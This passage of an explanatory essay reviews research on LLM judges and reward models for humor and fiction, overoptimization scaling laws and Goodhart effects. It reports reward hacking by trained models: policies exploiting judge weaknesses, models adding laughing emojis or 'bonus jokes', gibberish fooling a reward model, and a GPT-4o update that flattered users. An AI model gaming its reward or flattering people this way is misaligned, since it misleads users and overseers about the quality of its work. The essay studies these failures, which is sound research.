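The researchers also had judges compare all ten top captions with all ten lower ones. A former cartoon editor of the magazine chose the right group 94% of the time, the best GPT-4 setup 78%, and crowd workers a little under 60%. Comparing groups should be much easier than comparing pairs, because errors about individual captions partly cancel, so the editor's 94% is not comparable with the 61% for single pairs. If a judge scored each caption with independent, normally distributed errors and added up the scores, 61% on pairs would become about 81% on groups of ten. The crowd workers did no better on groups than on pairs, so they probably weren't considering all 20 captions. The GPT-4 judges tended strongly to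 answer "A" when comparing groups. For some examples they kept answering "A" when the researchers swapped the two groups, so the researchers had to raise the threshold for that answer.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tested experts on single pairs. They recruited five people well known in the world of the caption contest, including Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created it. They also tried to improve GPT-4o as a judge. The results, as percentages of pairs judged correctly, were:

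| Judge | Top ten vs. about 1,000 | Ranks in the 30s vs. low 300s |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 66 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67 | 54 |
| o1, prompted | 69 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on votes | 82 | 63 |
| Five experts, average | 78 | 62 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84 | 66 |
| Best expert | 85 | 68 |

The fine-tuned model and the best expert scored too close together to tell which is better, because the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind. The experts' pairs in the first column were also slightly easier, since they always included the contest's top-ranked caption.

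Part of the problem was that GPT-4o hadn't seen the cartoons. It worked from machine-written descriptions, and 23.5% of those contained mistakes. One description turned two snakes, one of them halfway through swallowing a calf-like animal, into a turtle and a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy from 70% to 73%, and adding explanations of the jokes by a stronger model raised it to 76%. (GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.)

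Zhou and colleagues then tried prompting the model to imitate a particular person's taste. The best of nine personas, a female lawyer, scored 76.5% on 200 pairs. GPT-4o scored 73.5% as Bob Mankoff, the same as with no persona. Fine-tuning the model on the audience's choices in 5,580 pairs from other contests helped much more. So the model's main weakness seems to have been a lack of information about what this audience liked, which the fine-tuning largely corrected.

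The second column of the table is more worrying for training, because as a policy improves, its scorer has to tell good captions from slightly better ones. Even the fine-tuned model got this right only 63% of the time, and the experts found it just as hard. But these captions differ less in quality, so each mistake does less harm.

All these tests used captions written by people, but a scorer used in training has to judge captions written by a model. Zhang and colleagues compared ten captions by Claude 3 Opus with the ten best human ones for the same cartoon. The GPT-4 judge that scored best on human captions preferred Claude's 54% of the time, while crowd workers preferred them 34% of the time. The former editor preferred Claude's only 1.6% of the time, explaining that the human captions were more concise and better phrased. A judge can therefore do well on human jokes and still overrate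 a language model's.

### Newer judges

These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Shang and colleagues tested later ones on pairs of human-written captions from 200 contests. GPT-5 was right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 68.5%. Llama 3, a much smaller open model, improved from 53.5% to 60% after fine-tuning on ranked captions. All the judges scored lower on a second collection, GPT-5 by 3.5 points and the others by two points or less. GPT-5 is therefore somewhat better at this task than the GPT-4 models, though the two studies chose their pairs differently. It still scores lower than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older model trained on the contest's votes.

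Shang and colleagues went on to use GPT-5 as their main evaluator for a caption-writing system. By its verdicts, the system's captions beat a top-ten human caption 66% of the time on one try, and at least once in five tries 89% of the time. The second number means little. Suppose the system's captions were never really funnier, and GPT-5 made mistakes at random 26.5% of the time. The system would still appear to win at least once in five tries with probability

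$$1 - 0.735^5 = 0.79$$

The GPT-4 judge seems to have been biased toward captions written by language models, which could explain the 66% for a single try. Random mistakes alone would produce only 26.5%.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried several ways of getting language models to judge jokes about news headlines. Asking for absolute scores failed. When Llama 3.3 70B rated four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5 and they combined the ratings into a score out of 100, 88.5% of the jokes got exactly 70. For 31% of the headlines, every joke got the same score. On a scale from 1 to 20, 83% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. Such scores are nearly useless for a training method like GRPO, which learns from differences between the scores of outputs in a group.

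Comparing jokes in pairs worked better, and the researchers combined the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model on the Elo scale that chess players use:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one point of $r$. In one tournament, GPT-5 had a rating of 1,315 and HumorGen-7B, a small humor-trained model, had 1,098. With that gap of 217 points, GPT-5 would be expected to win 78% of contests between the two.

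Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because each chose its own joke 87.5% of the time in contests on five headlines. The evidence of bias is much stronger for Gemini than for GPT-5. When Llama judged a full tournament on the same kind of task, GPT-5 won 84% of its contests and Gemini won only 63%, so GPT-5 may have chosen its own jokes because they were better.

The two judges they chose, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, ranked the nine competing models in almost the same order and agreed on 83% of individual contests. To compare them with people, the researchers had three annotators judge 90 pairs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.42 among the three people, 0.43 when Llama was added to the group, and 0.51 between the two language models. So Llama agreed with people about as well as people agreed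 with one another, though agreement was fairly low in both cases. In *HumorGen* (2026), which introduced the humor-trained model, three evaluators agreed on 31.7% of 60 pairs, and the LLM judge matched their consensus on 58.3%. A judge that picked between the two jokes at random would match the consensus at least that often about one time in eight.

Thousands of contests can produce a reliable ranking of models even if the judge is often wrong about single jokes, because random errors cancel out. Random errors partly cancel in training too, but systematic errors don't, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Whether a judge keeps making the same mistake therefore matters more for training than how often it is wrong.

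*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) found signs of shared mistakes in a larger test. In the online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity, a player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and showed each model every round twice, with the cards in a different order. The models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time.

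Part of this shared taste had little to do with the joke. All five models favored certain positions in the list. DeepSeek's model too often picked the third card, and Grok too often picked the last. Four of the five chose cards about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five chose cards about politics and identity less often. A simple formula that used only a card's position and topic, not the sentence it was supposed to complete, predicted Grok's choice in 36% of rounds.

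The low agreement with people is harder to interpret because each round has only one human choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would have agreed with the first. But the researchers also tried always picking the card that had won most often in other rounds, without reading the sentence, and this scored 19%, better than any of the language models. As with the cartoon captions, knowing what an audience had liked before helped more than using a stronger model.

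### Judging prose

Longer creative writing is harder to score, partly because a scorer can pick the better of two stories by spotting obvious flaws, such as grammatical mistakes, without any sense of style. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such clues. They had 20 language models write texts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and discarded any with obvious errors. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were similar. The resulting dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese.

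Four standard reward models, which output only a number, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, since such models reach 95% on a benchmark that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions. In the English part of the "Funny" category, which includes fan fiction and internet slang, the 14 judges averaged 49%, about the same as guessing.

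One model did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It is a generative reward model, a type that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the score for generative reward models in general, but the other two in the study scored between 50% and 63%. Writing out reasoning can't fully explain the higher score, because LLM judges that reason at length did no better than those that don't. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48% in English.

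The results for the standard models also call for some caution. One of the four is a reward model for mathematics, so it isn't surprising that it does poorly on poems. Two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The researchers emphasize how widely accuracy varies by genre, with scores on Chinese poetry ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. But almost all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre probably contained only about 11 pairs.

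The judges' results on English scripts are harder to dismiss, because they averaged 32% and 13 of the 14 scored below 50%. There are only 23 pairs, but if the judges had been guessing, about half of them should have scored above 50%. They seem to share a preference for the kind of script that the human annotators liked less. Training a policy on their verdicts would be worse than training it on random ones, because the policy would learn to write worse scripts by the annotators' standards.

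In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got better results with stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge they tried without special training, agreed with readers' preferences in 73% of pairs. They then trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and a generative one both reached 78%. So an ordinary reward model can learn to score fiction without written reasoning if it is trained on judgments of fiction.

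Ying and colleagues object that Reddit votes reflect a story's popularity and when its author posted it, as well as its quality. The 78% also applies to new stories from the same website, so it may not hold elsewhere. Tikhonov and Ivanov's joke model, which also learned from Reddit votes, did hardly better than guessing on other people's judgments. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had eight hours of training with a scoring guide that reserves the top mark for writing fit to publish, and the researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed. A high score on this benchmark therefore means agreement with a trained panel, whose preferences may differ from those of ordinary readers.

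Some researchers avoid ratings altogether. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained models on a version of the board game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the board it refers to. In their example, "platform" could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". A second language model does the guessing, and the clue's score is

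$$\frac{\text{target words guessed}}{\text{all target words}} - \frac{\text{wrong words guessed}}{\text{all wrong words}} - \frac{\text{guesses not on the board}}{\text{all guesses}}$$

Scoring whether a clue works is objective, and the same clue can keep working however many times people have used it. But a clue can work without anyone finding it delightful, so this score can't replace ratings of jokes or stories.

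### What the ratings leave out

Suppose that a joke's value to a listener falls by the same proportion each time they hear it, so that after $n$ hearings it is

$$V_n = V_0\, e^{-\lambda n}$$

where $V_0$ is its value when new and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. First-exposure ratings all come from people with $n = 0$, for whom $V_n = V_0$ whatever $\lambda$ is. If jokes never faded ($\lambda = 0$), the ratings would be exactly the same as if they lost 86% of their value after one hearing ($\lambda = 2$). Another million ratings would give a better estimate of $V_0$ and still reveal nothing about $\lambda$.

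Raters aren't always seeing a joke for the first time, but this doesn't help much without a record of what each rater had seen. A joke with a mediocre average might be a mediocre joke that was new to everybody or an excellent one that half the raters already knew. The *New Yorker* voters probably tired of some jokes, because they saw one caption after another for the same cartoon. With thousands of entries, the coffee cups must have inspired more than one joke about cows, and a voter who had just read three of them might well have rated the fourth lower. The dataset that Zhang and colleagues released consists of cartoons, captions and ratings, so a scorer trained on it would treat the lower rating as a measure of the caption itself.

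Scorers can partly judge staleness from the jokes they have already encountered. People have heard knock-knock jokes for years, so their ratings of a new one reflect what was already stale at the time. Language models are trained on old jokes and many complaints about them. In *HumorRank*, Llama could label the losing joke in each contest a cliché, and it did so for about half of its own losing jokes. An LLM judge may therefore be quite good at spotting jokes that everyone has heard. But unless someone gives it newer information, it can't account for anything that happened after its training ended, such as a user hearing a joke yesterday or a popular model telling the same joke to a million people.

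Developers could include the listener's history in an LLM judge's prompt, but none of the tests described here did so. Zhou and colleagues came closest. Their personas described the audience but not what it had already read, and they hardly changed the judge's accuracy.

The Cards Against Humanity data could show how jokes become less funny when repeated, because the same cards keep coming up. The game deals ten of its roughly 2,070 punchline cards each round, so after about 200 rounds a player has seen many of them more than once. The logs identify the player in about half of the rounds that Fettach and colleagues sampled. If they also record the order of play, researchers could check whether players are less likely to pick a card they have already seen. The popularity method that beat all five language models gives each card a single win rate, regardless of how often the player has seen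 it.

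## What happens to true value as the score is pushed up

Suppose for now that the audience never changes and every listener hears every joke for the first time. Repetition then does no harm, and only the reward model's errors and the limits of the jokes themselves can keep true value from rising. Training can still end in overoptimization, which Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the scores no longer reflect what people want.

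### A stand-in for people

To find where the harm begins, researchers must measure true value at many points in training, and asking people each time would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

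The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$V_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad V_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$a$ sets how fast value rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

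The square root appears because each further gain requires a larger move from the starting policy, even with a perfect scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Doubling this limit takes four times the divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so someone who draws 100 samples would need about 5 million to double the limit.

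With the made-up constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b = 2.5$, where the value is $a^2/4b = 1.25$. This peak is at $d^2 = 6.25$ nats, or roughly 1,400 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The first dozen samples bring 75% of the possible gain. Fifty, the number Tikhonov and Ivanov generated for each task in the joke-writing contest, bring 90%. With these constants, best-of-n would waste a lot of computing before it did much harm, since 60,000 samples, far past the peak, still give 93% of the best value.

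Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Under reinforcement learning, true value peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants have to be fitted separately for this method, because those in the example would put the peak at nearly 3,000 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so a given number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

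### Better reward models and earlier stopping

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. In the example, halving $b$ to 0.1 doubles the peak value to 2.5 and moves the peak to 25 nats. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach that point, so in practice nobody would see the decline.

More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

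$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and in their model the data say nothing about any others. The most the policy can do is pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter.

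In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. A formula using $\log M$ without the square root did almost as well, so it is more certain that the improvement is slow than that it has this exact shape. The paper also concludes that $K$ should be about equal to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons, that is 11.5 nats if all are relevant to the prompt and 6.9 nats if only one in a hundred is.

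In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't produce better outputs at any given distance from the starting policy. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the penalty tenfold lowered the proxy score and improved the policy's win rate, and that putting a lower cap on the reward had a similar effect. The two results are compatible, because a run that has gone past its peak would also do better if it stopped earlier.

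It is hard to know when to stop pushing the score up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, true value has at most one peak for best-of-n and some related methods. This means there is a single best stopping point, but finding it requires samples of the true value. For a joke writer, that means having people rate the optimized jokes, which the reward model was supposed to make unnecessary.

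### Can true value grow without limit?

Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall, while the limit in Aouad and colleagues' formula keeps rising forever, if very slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out some conditions that decide between the two. They write the proxy score as

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. What matters is the upper tail of $X$, meaning how often the reward model overrates an output by an enormous amount. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise. Human heights have a light tail and personal fortunes have a heavy one.

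The hopeful case is easiest to see when $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Among outputs with a proxy score of $u$, the average true value is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If true value and error vary equally, half of each extra point of score reflects true value. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score always means a better output on average. Kwa and colleagues extend this result to other light-tailed errors. They show that weakening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit if the errors are independent of true value and true value has no upper limit.

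Heavy tails change this. Suppose a reward model overrates outputs by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^3$. A policy could tell its usual jokes 99% of the time and spend the other 1% on outputs that the model overrates by more than 1,000 points. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced outputs overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 tries, it would gain the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability $e^{-x}$, either approach would require about 10 nats.

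With a heavy tail, the proxy score can rise arbitrarily high while the KL penalty barely increases and the audience gets almost the same jokes as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that policies that do this exist, but not that training will find them. Best-of-n is partly protected because it can only choose among the outputs it samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$.

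Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of real reward models. When they scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only 0.03 points.

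These results suggest that the errors have light tails. But if they were also independent of true value, the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

### Jokes don't fit the assumptions

The hopeful case holds only if true value has no upper limit, and amusement probably has one, because people can only laugh so hard. If so, true value would level off even with an accurate scorer, and with an inaccurate one the policy might not reach the limit.

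Suppose that 80% of a model's jokes are worth 1 on the *New Yorker* scale, 18% are worth 2 and 2% are worth 3, so the average is 1.22. A developer keeps only the jokes that score above a threshold, then raises it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, eventually nearly all the remaining jokes are worth 3. If the errors have a heavy tail like the one above, the average ends up back at 1.22. With an exponential tail, $e^{-2x}$, it levels off at 2.1. A developer who saw true value level off at 2.1 might easily conclude that the model couldn't produce funnier jokes, when a better scorer would have found some.

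Independence is even less plausible for jokes, because a reward model's errors depend on what the text contains. LLM judges overrated irrelevant answers in oogiri, for example, so large errors went with bad jokes. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is perfect for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for everything between −1 and 1. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling output that got lucky, so true value stays below 1 however high the score goes. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is actually 1, since the best of the middling outputs need the least luck.)

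Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study dependence between value and error more generally in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If value and error both follow bell curves and value varies more than error, true value keeps growing even when the two are correlated. They call this case "benign", although the score becomes almost useless for ranking the outputs at the very top. They also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest for the worst outputs, so pushing the score up drives true value down to its minimum.

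A simpler model produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores follow two different bell curves. The same mathematics works for good and bad jokes. If good jokes score higher on average ($\mu_g > \mu_b$) but the scores of bad jokes are more spread out ($\sigma_b > \sigma_g$), best-of-n improves at first because most of the high scores belong to good jokes. With enough samples, the very highest score comes from a bad joke with a large error. This happens at around

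$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_g - \mu_b)^2}{2(\sigma_b - \sigma_g)^2}\right)$$

Suppose good jokes score 3 points higher than bad ones on average. If the standard deviation is 1 point larger for bad jokes, the highest-scoring bad joke is expected to overtake the highest-scoring good one at about 90 samples. If it is half a point larger, this takes about 66 million. A developer who wants to draw more samples may therefore gain more by reducing the spread of bad jokes' scores than by slightly widening the average gap.

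Errors about the best jokes also matter more than errors about the rest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the case where true value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 10%. By the formula, the average output rises to just above the 92nd percentile as optimization gets stronger, then falls back to the 90th. Reversing the worst 10% instead has almost no effect on the average. This matters for humor because even a model fine-tuned on the caption contest's votes could pick the better of two good captions only 63% of the time.

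A developer can rule out infinite scores by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that this backfires when true value has a heavy tail, as a stock trader's profits do, but that is not a problem for jokes if amusement has a ceiling. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that with a capped score, a heavy tail means that many outputs score near the maximum. The score may then no longer distinguish a good joke from a great one.

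### Newer tests

The same rise and fall appears in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern on unfamiliar tasks when the reward came from a rubric, a checklist that an LLM judge applies to each output. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward for answers to health questions rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave them lower and lower scores. The training judge was crediting answers for information they didn't contain.

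Rubrics may be especially weak for creative work because they can reward what an output contains without penalizing its faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90% of the weight rewarded outputs for containing something, while 9% penalized faults. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the items that rewarded content, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the items that penalized faults. A rubric for jokes with the same imbalance might reward a surprising comparison and a call-back without penalizing the output for then explaining them.

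Staying close to the starting policy doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, but training logs often give the divergence per token (a word or word fragment), so the figure for a whole answer may have been much larger. By the end of training, far fewer answers were right, though they were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

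Reward models can also make much larger errors than ordinary sampling reveals. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by training a model without a KL penalty. The model produced gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random gibberish scored −3.4, so a developer who tested the reward model on random text would have seen nothing wrong. This weakens the evidence that sampled texts provide for light tails, though a KL penalty should keep a model from producing most gibberish.

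*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a much stronger gold judge, a model of about 120 billion parameters. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy ended up overoptimized, although larger training judges delayed the decline in the gold judge's scores and raised their peak. The training judges scored outputs from 0 to 9, and most policies reached 9 while the gold judge's scores fell. Neither this cap on the score nor a KL penalty prevented overoptimization.

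With judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's own examples, gold scores kept rising throughout training, but this didn't show that the problem was solved. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of the most successful policies had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that exploited weaknesses in the gold judge. The same trick worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

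In any experiment that uses a gold model, a rising gold score shows rising true value only if the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap can exist even when the labels come from people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts that the update did well on standard tests and that users in trials preferred it, though some expert testers said it "felt off". The update flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later.

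## What happened when models were trained to be funny

Since 2024, researchers and hobbyists have trained language models to be funny using LLM judges, checklists, formulas for surprise, and reward models fitted to votes. The scores usually rose, but it is harder to tell whether the jokes got funnier, because few of the projects had people rate them.

### Training on caption votes

Zhang and colleagues used their *New Yorker* ratings to train models as well as to test judges. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave it written descriptions of the cartoons, and fitted a reward model to pairs of human captions. They used the reward model for best-of-n sampling from the original Mistral and for reinforcement learning with PPO. They also tried DPO. Before running PPO or DPO, they fine-tuned Mistral to imitate human captions so it would learn the format.

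Each version then wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. One GPT-4 judge decided whether the model's ten captions were funnier overall than ten human captions, and another compared the funniest caption from each group. The table shows the percentage of cartoons on which the model won.

| Version of Mistral 7B | All ten vs. human top ten | All ten vs. median human captions | Funniest vs. human top ten | Funniest vs. median human captions |
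|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 26 | 2 | 13 |
| Best-of-n | 7 | 36 | 2 | 10 |
| Imitation only | 4 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9 | 25 | 2 | 13 |
| DPO | 9 | 31 | 10 | 30 |

In the overall comparison, best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning against three of the four groups of human captions, though both used the same reward model. Reinforcement learning did better only against the contest's top ten, by two cartoons out of 91. DPO did best when only the funniest single caption was compared.

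PPO raised the reward model's scores, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that it led Mistral to write captions unlike those the reward model had learned from, which made the scores unreliable. Jokes are especially vulnerable to this because changing one word can ruin them. DPO avoids the problem because it learns only from captions people wrote and voted on.

The comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning isn't quite fair, because they started from different models. Best-of-n used the original Mistral, while PPO started from a version trained to imitate human captions. That training had made Mistral worse, probably because most of the captions weren't very funny. PPO raised the win rate against median human captions from 14% to 25%, which only brought it back to about the original Mistral's level. The reward model therefore seems to have been useful in training, and PPO's poor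 result is partly due to the imitation step. But the imitation step can't explain why PPO did worse than DPO, which started from the same weakened model.

One of the test cartoons showed aliens at a shopping mall. In the caption by the DPO version of Mistral, the speaker had assumed that nobody else could pronounce "H&M". This sounds like a joke, but it's hard to say what is supposed to be funny about it. The winning human caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?"

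Using a bigger model helped far more than any of this training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, without humor training, beat the human top ten on 34% of cartoons, and GPT-4o did so on 45%. The judges were also GPT models, which can overrate captions by language models, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Training against LLM judges

In 2025 a hobbyist trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be funny without using any human votes. Qwen wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 graded them, and the hobbyist used GRPO to train Qwen to get higher grades. When the hobbyist asked GPT-4.1 only for a funniness score from 1 to 5, Qwen kept telling well-known jokes. We'd expect this if GPT-4.1 rated each joke as if nobody had heard it.

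The hobbyist then gave GPT-4.1 a longer rubric that also rewarded originality. The scores rose and the jokes became absurd. One joke that included a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 out of 10 for originality. Qwen also learned to add a "bonus joke" at the end, which seemed to earn extra credit. The hobbyist thought the rubric gave originality too much weight, so the next version asked for one funniness score and only told the judge to consider originality. Scores rose again, partly through jokes about the devil cheating people, but the hobbyist found the jokes much less funny than GPT-4.1's scores suggested.

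An absurd ending is an easy way to be original. It breaks an expectation, but making the surprise make sense takes more work, and a judge that gives points for originality may not check whether the writer has done that. Prompting the judge better might have helped. One reader asked Claude to grade one of the jokes and got a 6. After the reader told it to expect both good and bad jokes and to be honest, it gave a 3 and some accurate criticism. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7.

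A developer trained Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, to be funny. The developer divided funniness into seven properties that seemed easier to check than whether a joke was funny, such as whether it names specific people and whether it sticks to one premise. Another language model scored each property, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. After a few hundred training steps, Kimi was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji, because the emojis went with higher scores. The developer then added an eighth rule that gave zero to any output with laughing emojis, hedging or remarks about the joke itself.

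The ban dealt with the emojis but not with the reason the grader had rewarded them. None of the seven properties involved emojis, so the grader must have been giving credit for something outside its instructions. Banning one such feature leaves any others in place. The developer published samples of the trained model's jokes but no audience ratings.

The same developer had earlier tried to use real reactions, planning to train a model on TikTok comments ranked by likes. But some of the top comments, with 50,000 likes, were just rows of laughing emojis. People post those because the video was funny, so a model trained on the likes would learn to write reactions to jokes instead of jokes. The developer also asked GPT-4o-mini for funny and unfunny versions of the same material. The "funny" versions were long and frantic, while the "unfunny" ones were often closer to deadpan comedy.

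### Rewarding surprise and relevance

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to build the theory of incongruity and resolution into the reward. Lange used a formula called CoVO, the "Context-based score for Value and Originality", which Franceschelli and Musolesi had developed for creative text:

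$$\text{CoVO}(x, y) = \lambda_v \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda_o \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the description of a cartoon, $y$ is a caption, and the probabilities come from a frozen language model. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ set how much relevance and surprise count. The surprise part, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, is high when the model would be unlikely to write that caption for that cartoon. The relevance part, $\log p(x \mid y)$, is high when someone could work out the cartoon from the caption. For the cartoon of a meeting with gigantic coffee cups, the caption about passing a cow scores well for surprise because few writers would think of a cow. It scores well for relevance if the model can get from a cow back to milk and coffee.

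Lange averaged both parts over the tokens so that length alone couldn't raise a caption's score. Neither part measures whether the surprise makes sense, so in the basic formula, halving a caption's probability adds $0.69\lambda_o$ to the score whether the caption is wittier or just stranger.

Lange fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on nearly 70,000 captions from the top tenth of the *New Yorker* contests, then trained it with GRPO. In the main version, half of the reward was CoVO and half came from a judge, a reward model trained on the contest's votes. On unseen cartoons, the judge picked the better of two captions 65% of the time.

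The judge's mistakes were systematic. In one cartoon, hunters have camped on a mammoth's back. Voters preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which works if the reader sees the hunters as skin parasites. The judge gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a more conventional caption that works without the picture. It also marked down captions containing an @ sign, which usually came before the writer's name. Deleting the sign and the name raised the score in 70% of cases.

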